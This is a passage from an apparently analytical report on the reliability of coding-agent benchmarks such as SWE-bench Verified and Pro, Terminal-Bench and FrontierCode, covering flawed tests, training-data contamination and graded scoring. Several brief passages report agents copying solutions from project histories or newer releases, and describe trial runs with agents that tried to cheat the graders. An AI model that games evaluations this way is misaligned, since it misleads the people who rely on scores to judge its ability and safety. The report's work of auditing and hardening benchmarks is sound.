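This example also shows that the method risks rejecting acceptable repairs. The task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention passwords that aren't text, so a programmer could reasonably object to the new test. They tried to prevent unfair tests by checking them against alternative repairs that three language models had judged correct, and loosening any test that rejected one. Some of the rejected repairs may still be acceptable, so 19.8% is an estimate of the share that are wrong.

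Dong and colleagues used these stronger tests to check whether verifier errors affect the ranking. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing repairs. The ranking would stay the same if every agent lost the same share, but the share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% and varied between agents by more than sampling noise would explain. The typical variation was about 2 points, several times the 0.2 to 0.4 points that usually separate neighbours on the leaderboard.

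Correcting the verdicts shrank the first tier from 23 agents to five. Better tests can identify a leading group that the original tests did not distinguish, but they did not help rank adjacent agents. The correction reversed the order of 8 of the 18 adjacent pairs that had not been exactly tied, and deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8. Dong and colleagues rightly conclude that the order of adjacent agents was already noise before the correction.

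A project may reject even a correct repair. METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing repairs by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat this result as a fundamental limit on their ability. The result is still a reason not to assume that an agent scoring 80% has done 80% of the maintainers' work.

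### Right answers that fail

OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to select the benchmark's 500. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

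They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests insist on a particular way of writing the repair. One task asks for support for Python's type hints in diagrams, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions. A working repair that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for something the task did not ask for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function. The original developer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three.
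- The other 5.1% have various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit started from failures, so it was also unlikely to find the kind of weak tests that Yu and colleagues found. Overly strict tests can go unnoticed while agents are weak, as they did on CORE-Bench.

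Liu and colleagues doubt that defects explain the shared failures. They cite annotators' estimates, made before any of these agents existed, of how long each task would take a human. Of the 285 tasks that all of the top ten solved, annotators rated 49% as taking under 15 minutes. Of the 51 that none solved, they rated only 14% as taking under 15 minutes and 33% as taking more than an hour. Difficulty clearly matters, but a difficult task can also be flawed, and these estimates don't show how many of the 51 are flawed.

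OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. If all 82 were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least about 50 of them. Some of these were presumably easier than the reviewers thought, because a model can sometimes guess a missing name from the project's naming conventions. The model must have learned the answers to the others in training.

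### Answers from the training data

Contamination is hard to avoid on SWE-bench, since the tasks and their solutions come from public projects that many model developers use as training data. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

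OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the solutions and up to 15 turns to find questions that made the other model reveal details it could only have remembered. One judge model rated how much the other model revealed, and a second checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases.

The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest memorisation. GPT-5.2 reproduced a short fix after a hint that described the desired behaviour almost completely, but a good programmer could have written the same fix from that hint without having seen the original. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, which is much harder to explain without memorisation. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the problem text, the new code and its exact line numbers from the task ID alone.

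These examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training. That conclusion goes beyond the published evidence, because OpenAI did not report what share of the tasks each model remembered or how many points this added.

Other researchers have tried to measure the effect:

- *Familiar and unfamiliar projects.* Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models saw only the description of a bug and had to name the file that contained it. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects from outside the benchmark.
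- *Age of the task.* Liu and colleagues found no significant link between a task's age and how often the top ten solved it. This is weak evidence against contamination, because SWE-bench came out in 2023 and models from 2025 could have seen all of its tasks, old and new.
- *Traces of the repair.* Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, first ask a model to complete unusual snippets of a project's code. Many exact completions suggest that the project was in the training data. They then check whether the repair was still part of the project's code at the model's training cutoff. When they removed the tasks that met both conditions, the success rates of the top ten submissions fell by more than a fifth on tasks that take humans one to four hours.
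- *Similarity to the reference.* *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes reorganising existing code, compares successful answers with the original developers' code. The overlap was far too small for copying from memory.
- *Repetition.* *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) has a model solve the same task in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will come out the same each time while a reasoned one will vary.

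None of these checks is conclusive. For most of the tasks that remain after Wu and colleagues' filter, the developers later removed or rewrote the repair, and such tasks may simply be harder. A model can also reproduce the idea behind a memorised repair in new wording, which a text comparison would miss. Conversely, a simple bug may have one obvious repair that the model produces in every session without having memorised it.

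SWE-bench Verified is thus certainly contaminated, but the extent is unclear. Wu and colleagues found that the loss from removing contaminated tasks fell from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which suggests that newer models depend less on contamination. An effect of a few points would still be enough to reorder the top ten, whose scores span 3.6 points.

### SWE-bench Pro before and after repair

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and cover several programming languages. Over eight months that began before this recommendation, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

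For this second audit, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI had reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before looking at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

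The four kinds of flaws were overly strict tests, instructions that left out a requirement, instructions that misled the agent, and tests that checked too little. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about the last kind, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

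Here too, "broken" tasks are not always impossible to pass. Each review found flaws that should make correct answers fail in at least 23% of the benchmark, even excluding tasks whose tests check too little. If no agent could pass these tasks, scores could not exceed about 77%, but the best model had already reached 80.3%. Some agents may have had help, since according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

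Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repairing 391 and removing 89. They changed or dropped 66% of the benchmark, about twice the share that OpenAI had called broken. Many of the repairs were technical. In 223 tasks, for instance, the only specific change was to the files that control grading.

When engineers flagged and rewrote a task, a second engineer who had not seen the original or its solution had to solve the new version from the instructions alone. In one such case, agents had followed the original instructions and reported a name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample", so the rewritten task includes an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. The team discarded tasks with faulty tests, including one whose test accepted a storage function that stored nothing.

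Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, or all but four. This indicates mastery, since almost no failures were left to explain once the team had repaired the measurement. Part of the improvement over 80.3% comes from newer models rather than the repairs.

The team had also used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find faulty tasks, which could have biased the selection in favour of those two models. Any effect seems to have been small, because Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, which took no part in the search, scored 99.1% and 97.5%. The top two agents are tied, but the fifth-placed agent, at 95.6%, is clearly behind the leader, and the weakest of the eleven scored 87.2%. The tasks therefore still separate the other agents even though the best ones have almost fully mastered them.

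### Agents that tie on one test and not on another

Agents that tie on familiar tasks may also differ on other kinds. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on EsoLang-Bench, which asks for short programs in deliberately strange programming languages. Brainfuck, for example, has only a handful of one-character commands, and a Befunge-98 program runs in several directions across a grid. The problems are simple, such as sorting a list of numbers, and models solve nearly all of them in Python.

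Each agent worked through 80 problems in each of four languages. It could run its programs any number of times but could submit each one for grading only three times. The table compares the average score over the four languages with published scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | EsoLang-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, very high effort | 78.2% | 99.7% |
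| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |

The six agents' scores span 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 88.4 points on EsoLang-Bench. The first four are within 2.8 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, which is about one standard error for an unpaired comparison. The same four range from 11.3% to 99.7% on EsoLang-Bench.

The agents used different scaffolds, but this is probably not the main reason. When Sharma and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode on Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the results were similar.

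Much of the gap comes from one strategy. The strongest agents usually wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code, and reused parts of those programs from one problem to the next. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Sonnet 4.6 had solved only 12. A written description of the strategy did not help it, but with a small library of Python helpers it solved 64, as many as Opus had without the ban. The same library raised Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7.

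This makes the 88-point spread harder to interpret. An agent that discovers the strategy gains on dozens of problems at once, so the 80 problems in a language are far from independent, and the spread exaggerates how precisely the test measures ability. The spread also doesn't prove that SWE-bench Verified is wrong about repairs to Python projects, where the agents may be close. But the comparison does show that a tie on SWE-bench Verified can't be treated as a tie in general programming ability. EsoLang-Bench also has little room left at the top. GPT-5.4 failed only one of its 320 problems, so a better agent could not demonstrate its advantage on this benchmark.

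## Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one

When the best agents on a benchmark tie, the usual response is to retire the benchmark and replace it with a harder one. Nadgir and colleagues give several examples: MMLU-Pro followed MMLU, HumanEval+ followed HumanEval, and ARC-AGI is on its third version. The reasoning is that tied top scores mean the tasks are too easy, and that harder tasks will separate the systems again.

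Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, provides good evidence for this reasoning. Its team released version 3.0 in July 2026 because many older tasks had become too easy and the scores had bunched together. In its announcement, Terminal-Bench compares six models on versions 2.1 and 3.0:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
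| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

The range from best to worst score grew from 9.2 points on version 2.1 to 19.5 on version 3.0. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which both ran in Claude Code, grew from 4.9 to 12.7 points. A rough unpaired calculation that treats each score as a single run puts this gap at 0.8 standard errors on version 2.1 and 1.7 on version 3.0. By this measure, the harder version separated the two models about twice as well, despite having 74 tasks instead of 89.

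A new version also lets developers add kinds of work that the old one lacked. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) lists finance, accounting, engineering and mathematics among the areas it covers. A model trained before the release also can't have learned the answers to newly written tasks, but this benefit fades if the tasks are public. Within about six weeks, Terminal-Bench 3.0's developers had to remove two of the 74 tasks because solutions to them were public.

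The argument is weaker than this evidence suggests, because a tie does not necessarily mean that the tasks are too easy. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI led with 83.4% and Fable 5 in Claude Code followed with 83.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. But each of the 89 tasks had been solved by at least one agent, so the leaders could still gain about 17 points. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4%, according to Snorkel AI's *Coding benchmarks for real-world software engineering*. Version 2.1 was stagnant when its successor appeared, but a better agent could still break the tie.

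Harder tasks don't necessarily separate the leading models from each other. Version 3.0 separated the leaders from the models behind them, but at launch the top two were effectively tied, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4% and Fable 5 at 33.8%, a difference of less than half a task.

### Hard tasks and broken tasks

Developers who want a hard benchmark look for tasks that current agents fail. For Terminal-Bench 3.0, the target was for the best models at release to solve at most 30% of tasks. But agents also fail broken tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks have defects that make them impossible to pass, and agents fail 20% of the other 950. The agents would fail 190 sound tasks and all 50 broken ones. In a benchmark built only from those failures, about 21% of the tasks would be broken, compared with 5% of the candidates.

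Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* contains 82 tasks selected from 6,627 candidates in 54 benchmarks. It reports that finding difficult tasks was easy compared with telling them apart from broken ones. A task that no leading agent solves often has instructions that contradict its verifier.

Review before release catches only some of these defects. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) presented version 2.0 as harder and better verified than version 1.0, which had a task that depended on YouTube's changing bot protections. But in *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of version 2.0's 89 tasks. In nine of them, according to Terminal-Bench (2026), software or services outside the benchmark had changed since its release. In another, the instructions specified a query in one database language, but the tests were written for a different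 one.

The repairs, released as version 2.1, hardly changed the order of the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues compared (rank correlation 0.958). They raised scores by up to 12 points, so the defects had made agents look less able than they were. For version 3.0, the team added several rounds of expert review and trial runs with agents that tried to cheat, but it still had to fix 19 of the 74 tasks soon after release.

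### From SWE-bench Verified to FrontierCode

The best-known example in coding is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024 and abandoned in February 2026. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, mainly because it was less contaminated. Its probes had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there, and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution word for word. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, four and a half months later, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

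SWE-bench Pro had less contamination than its predecessor, but its tasks had also been extracted by programs from the histories of software projects. OpenAI explains that people wrote the original problem reports and tests for each other, often during long discussions, so a report, a repair and its tests do not always make a self-contained task. Choosing longer repairs does not solve this problem. After another team repaired or removed the faulty tasks, the best agent solved nearly all of those that remained, so the faults had caused some of the apparent difficulty.

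OpenAI then called for benchmarks that experienced software developers write specifically for testing models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, describes one such benchmark, with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The task instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, because the agent is supposed to work out some requirements from the existing code, as a human contributor would.

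The tasks are private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro. Even private tasks can have answers online if they come from real projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that a later revision gives zero to any run that consulted a source containing the solution. Snorkel AI reports a similar problem with Senior SWE-bench, another new benchmark, where agents copied fixes from newer releases of the software they were supposed to repair.

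### How FrontierCode grades a change

A maintainer may turn down a change that works because it is hard to read, alters unrelated files or comes without useful tests. FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge the change, that is, accept it into the project. For each task, the maintainer writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each, and marks some of the criteria as blocking. A blocking criterion is one whose failure would stop the maintainer from merging. The score for one attempt is then:

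score = 0, if the change fails any blocking criterion

score = (weight of the criteria it meets) / (weight of all criteria), otherwise

Suppose a rubric has three blocking criteria with a weight of 2 each and four others with a weight of 1 each. A change that meets all the blocking criteria and two of the others earns 8 of the 10 points and scores 80%. A change that meets everything except one blocking criterion also earns 8 points, but it scores zero.

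Lu and colleagues check the criteria in several ways:

- Hidden tests check whether the code behaves correctly. If a task has many valid solutions, a language model first adapts the tests to details such as the function names that the agent chose.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they have to fail. A test that passes before the repair has not detected the problem.
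- Automatic checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much.
- Ordinary commands check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules.
- A language model judges qualities such as readability against written instructions.

Adapting the tests addresses a fault that OpenAI found in both versions of SWE-bench, where a correct repair could fail because it used a different name. Authors also had to test their own grading by trying to get a deliberately wrong solution to pass and checking that an unusual but valid one would. They wrote four solutions of different quality to confirm that the scores spread out.

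One task shows how strict a blocking criterion can be. The agent has to create a function for warning messages and use it wherever a program prints a warning. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way. But if somebody later redirects warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination, so the criterion requires the whole message to go through the new function.

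This is a sensible requirement for a maintainer, and tests of behaviour alone would miss it. But it also resembles the overly strict tests that OpenAI criticised, because the instructions do not explicitly mention the later lines of a warning. The criterion is fair only if a good contributor would infer it, and FrontierCode relies on the maintainer to judge that. Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in grading errors, but they describe the figure inconsistently. They present it once as a lower rate of wrong solutions that pass than on SWE-bench Pro, and once as fewer errors of both kinds than on other leading benchmarks.

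### FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0

The best score on FrontierCode rose soon after its launch. On 8 June 2026, the highest score on its 50 hardest tasks was 13.4%, from Claude Opus 4.8. The next day, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 29.3%, The Decoder reported.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version on 27 October. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. The tasks also have more blocking criteria, including some for thoroughness. If the instructions describe a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a related part, for example, the agent is expected to fix both. Cognition ran the same eight models on both versions, each at its best reasoning setting:

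| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

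The gap between first and fifth place tripled, from 7.1 points on version 1.1 to 21.2 on version 2.0. Version 2.0 has 132 tasks, so even a cautious estimate of the noise puts the new gap at about 3.7 standard errors, up from about one. The harder test succeeded in revealing a large difference between two leading models and the other six, but it did not show which of the two is better, since the 2.7 points between them are less than half a standard error.

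In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is 3.6 points above the October record, again too small a lead to be conclusive with 132 tasks. The score is still less than half of the maximum.

Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and so has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents. It also used Devin to look for ways to cheat the rubrics and as one of the scaffolds for running models. The results don't obviously favour the company. SWE-2, which judging by its name is probably Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth. Artificial Analysis runs its own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0, which provides a check on the scores but not on whether the rubrics are fair, because it uses the same ones.

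### Five versions of Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench went through five versions between May 2025 and August 2026. The table gives the best score around each release.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Best score | Time until the next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | 43.2% | about 6 months |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | under 65% | 6 months |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 83.4% | 2 months |
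| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 34.4% | about 6 weeks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 53.9% | – |

Only versions 2.0 and 3.0 were harder replacements, while versions 2.1 and 4.0 mostly repaired existing tasks. The original set lasted about six months before a harder one replaced it, and the second set lasted eight, so the shrinking intervals between versions don't show that agents are exhausting each one faster than the last.

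Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks from version 3.0 and added none. Two were removed because every current model from every major family had solved them in all five attempts. The new version also raised the time limit to eight hours per task so that the leading models rarely run out of time.

Scores rose after these changes. Opus 5 scored 42.7% on version 3.0, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports a score of 53.9% on version 4.0. Fable 5 gained 11 points and GPT-5.6 Sol only 3, which turned their tie into a 7-point lead for Fable 5. More time and repaired tasks probably explain much of the change, though the reasoning settings may have differed between the two sets of runs.

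By late November, the best score had risen to 67.2%. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro first with that score, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The top model still misses about a third of the possible score, but first and third place are only 3.1 points apart, or about two tasks. With one attempt per task, reliably detecting a true gap of that size would take about 3,700 tasks in an unpaired comparison.

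A general weakness of harder replacement benchmarks is that they often have fewer tasks, because hard tasks take a lot of work to write and check. Each task also takes more computing time to run. Harder tasks widen the gaps between models of clearly different ability, but with only 66 tasks, models of similar ability will tie at almost any level of difficulty.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

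Replacing a benchmark also interrupts the record of progress. The same Fable 5 model scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0. A reader who sees 83.8% for one model and 67.2% for a later one could easily think progress had reversed.

Dong and colleagues measured how common this problem is in model cards, the documents in which companies report test results for a new model. They examined 57 cards for the flagship models of seven laboratories, published between 2024 and 2026. For each result on an agent benchmark, they checked whether the laboratory's previous flagship had a result on the same benchmark, version and subset of tasks, with the same scaffold. On average, only a third of a card's agent-benchmark results met these conditions.

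The figure reflects more than the harm done by harder replacements, because this rule treats two results as incomparable even if only the scaffold changed, and Dong and colleagues note that companies switch benchmarks for many reasons, including contamination. But it means that readers can't use most of the agent results in a typical card to measure how much a company's models have improved.

One remedy is to run old models on the new version, which a large company can afford. By Snorkel AI's figures, testing Fable 5 on all of Terminal-Bench 4.0 cost about $7,300, and few models cost more. Rerunning only a few old models may also be enough. Dong and colleagues divided ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming-contest problems, into an "old" half and a harder "new" half, then used three agents' results on both halves to convert scores between them. This was only 1 to 3 points less accurate than rerunning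 every old model. However, both halves came from the same benchmark, and converting scores would be harder if the new version covered different kinds of work.

Readers can also use version numbers to tell which scores are comparable. Since version 4.0, a change in Terminal-Bench's first number means that the tasks or the available resources are different, so agents have to repeat the tasks, and scores from different major versions are not comparable. A change in the second number means that only the verifiers are different, so the maintainers can regrade saved work without running the agents again. Version 4.1, for example, applies updated verifiers to the same 66 tasks. A change in the third number leaves all results valid.

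### Saturated tests in safety decisions

A company may also use a benchmark to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI, for example, uses evaluations to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. Such tests are often meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so the difficulty of the tasks matters much more than whether models tie.

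Suppose a company wants to know whether a model could break into a well-defended network, but its test contains only easier break-ins. A model that genuinely can't do the easier ones is very unlikely to manage the hard one, so a low score is reassuring. A perfect score can't help rule out the ability, and it may be only weak evidence that the model has it. For example, suppose the company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability, and that every model with the ability and 95% of those without it would get full marks. A perfect score would then raise the estimate only to 21%.

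The cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench is already saturated, because GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. That score establishes the model's minimum ability but does not measure its maximum. A company in this position needs other evidence, or has to plan its safeguards on the assumption that the model may be capable of more than the benchmark tests.

A harder test is therefore easier to justify here than on a leaderboard. It only has to include tasks close to the dangerous ability, so that a low score becomes reassuring again, and it doesn't have to rank models. But the low score must reflect what the model can do. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, defects hid up to 12 points of an agent's performance, and on version 4.0 many of the remaining errors were refusals or answers that exceeded a length limit. Such failures make a model look slightly worse than it is on a leaderboard, but in a safety test they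 could lead a company to release a model with an ability it believes it has ruled out. Somebody therefore has to examine the failures before the company relies on the score.

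## Graded scores in place of pass or fail

Benchmark designers can separate agents that tie by adding harder tasks or by getting more information from each attempt at existing ones. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the agent's query and passes it if the time is below a limit. It then discards the time, so a query that barely meets the limit gets the same score as one that runs ten times faster.

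A graded score gives more credit for a faster program, a shorter route or a smaller error. In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) argue for graded scores, using a benchmark of 498 tasks in which agents speed up real Python projects. They argue that the percentage of tasks solved tends to be near 0% at first and near 100% later, which leaves little room to compare agents at either end. Their score divides the agent's speedup by an expert's. If the expert makes a program 5 times as fast and the agent makes it 1.2 times as fast, the agent scores 0.24. An agent that beats the expert scores more than 1.

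### ALE-Bench scored in four ways

Dong and colleagues rescored runs that other researchers had published to measure how much information a pass mark leaves out. Their clearest result comes from ALE-Bench, which Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) built from 40 past contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. In one problem, the program has to plan a route that visits each pickup point before its drop-off point, and shorter routes score higher. Finding the best possible answer would take far too much computation, so contestants keep improving their programs for hours or weeks. ALE-Bench calculates where an agent's program would have ranked among the human contestants and converts that rank into a performance figure, usually between 0 and 3500.

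The table shows how many tiers, or statistically separable groups, the top ten models form under four ways of scoring the same runs. The last column gives a version of Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index that compares the models task by task. A value near 1 means the top five are tied.

| Score | Tiers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Contest performance (official) | 3 | 0.07 |
| Pass or fail, against the median human contestant | 1 | 1.00 |
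| Partial credit up to the median human, none above | 1 | 0.93 |
| Credit below and above the median human | 3 | 0.03 |

With the pass mark at the median human, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, so their scores were almost indistinguishable. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, some by a wide margin. Partial credit below that level did not help separate the leading models, because they rarely scored below it. When Dong and colleagues kept pass or fail scoring below the median human and gave graded credit only above it, the models again separated into three tiers.

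The third tier is a little uncertain because there are only 40 problems. When these were resampled, pass-or-fail scoring gave a single tier every time, while the full graded score gave at least two tiers 99.6% of the time.

ALE-Bench has always used a graded score, so this tie never occurred on its real leaderboard. Dong and colleagues created the tie by setting a pass mark at the level of the median contestant, which is low for current agents. Sakana AI reports that its agent won one of these contests against 804 people. A defender of pass or fail could reasonably reply that the pass mark should be higher.

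### Raising the pass mark

Dong and colleagues tested that reply on the same 40 problems. They split 141 models into 46 from 2025 or earlier and 95 newer ones, and tried several pass marks on both groups.

| Score | Tiers, older top ten | Older models with zero | Tiers, newer top ten | Newer models with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 9% | 1 | 0% |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 89% | 2 | 73% |
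| Pass mark that best separates the older models | 2 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| A separate mark for each problem, which half the older models pass | 1 | 4% | 1 | 0% |
| Six marks for each problem | 2 | 0% | 3 | 0% |
| Clipped log-ratio (explained below) | 2 | 0% | 3 | 0% |

None of the single pass marks worked for both the older and the newer models. The winner's mark separated the best of the newer models, but most models in both groups failed every problem. The mark that suited the older models put the newer top ten back into a single tier.

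A pass mark separates two agents only if one usually scores above it and the other below. Suppose three agents typically achieve speedups of 2, 8 and 32. A pass mark of 4 separates the first agent from the other two, and a pass mark of 16 separates the third from the first two. Separating all three takes at least two marks, and adding more marks eventually gives a continuous score.

Even one extra grade can reveal differences that pass or fail hides. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, studied language-model judges whose ratings are converted to pass or fail. If every rating moves proportionally further from the cutoff, good answers look better and bad ones worse, but no verdict changes. A third grade adds a second cutoff, which some ratings will cross. Cole constructed 14 such changes, and adding a third grade revealed all of them, though none had been visible with two.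 These were artificial changes to one judge's ratings, so the result supports the principle but doesn't show how much a third grade would help on a real leaderboard.

Unlike dropping the tasks on which the leaders agree, which Liu and colleagues tried on SWE-bench Verified, grading adds information about each attempt.

Dong and colleagues' experiment on ALE-Bench raised the pass mark on a fixed set of problems, so it doesn't show that new tasks are useless. A new version of a benchmark usually brings new problems as well, and Terminal-Bench 3.0 did separate models that had been close on version 2.1. Dong and colleagues also had to estimate the release dates of 63 of the newer models, although the 32 with verifiable dates gave the same number of tiers.

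### The clipped log-ratio

A graded score needs a rule for converting measurements into credit. Let J be the measured quantity, such as a speedup, J_base the value for a simple baseline, and J_ref the value that a human or expert achieved. Dong and colleagues derive their rule from two requirements:

1. The unit of measurement should not matter. The credit can then depend only on the ratio x = J / J_base, since seconds and minutes give the same ratio.
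2. Credit should add up when improvements are combined. An agent that speeds up a program by a factor of x and then by a further factor of y should get the credit for x plus the credit for y, so f(xy) = f(x) + f(y).

The only continuous functions that meet the second requirement are f(x) = k log x, where k is a constant. Choosing k so that the reference scores exactly 1 gives

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

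Dong and colleagues then set negative values to 0 and values above 3 to 3. An attempt that fails the benchmark's correctness checks scores 0, however fast it is. The formula also works when lower values are better, as with runtimes, because both logarithms change sign.

Suppose the baseline speedup is 1 and the expert's is 4. The table compares the log-ratio score with pass-or-fail scoring and with a linear score, (J − J_base) / (J_ref − J_base).

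| Agent's speedup | Pass or fail | Linear | Log-ratio | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 33 | 3.32 | 3 |

With the linear score, a speedup of 100 on one task would count as much as matching the expert on 33 tasks. In real data from ALE-Bench, the top two of 40 problems contributed 79% of the linear score but only 11% of the log-ratio.

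The log-ratio has a similar weakness when the expert barely improved on the baseline. One SWE-fficiency task has an expert speedup of 1.001. An agent that doubled the program's speed would score almost 700 on it, and Dong and colleagues calculate that this one task would make up a third of the total score. Clipping reduces this effect, since no task can then contribute more than 3/n to an average over n tasks.

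The clip value of 3 is a convention. Dong and colleagues state that the number of tiers is the same with a clip of 2, a higher clip or none, but in their results the older ALE-Bench models form two tiers with the clip and one without it. The clip also brings back a ceiling. In the example, every speedup above 64 scores 3, so agents that all exceeded 64 would tie again. Only 4% of ALE-Bench runs reached the clip, and Dong and colleagues recommend replacing the reference if many runs do.

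The second requirement is debatable. If a query takes 60 seconds, doubling its speed saves 30 seconds. Going from 8 times to 16 times the original speed saves less than 4 seconds but earns the same credit. Equal credit seems fair for comparing agents' skill at optimisation, but the score doesn't measure how much time their programs save.

### Benchmarks where the extra credit helped less

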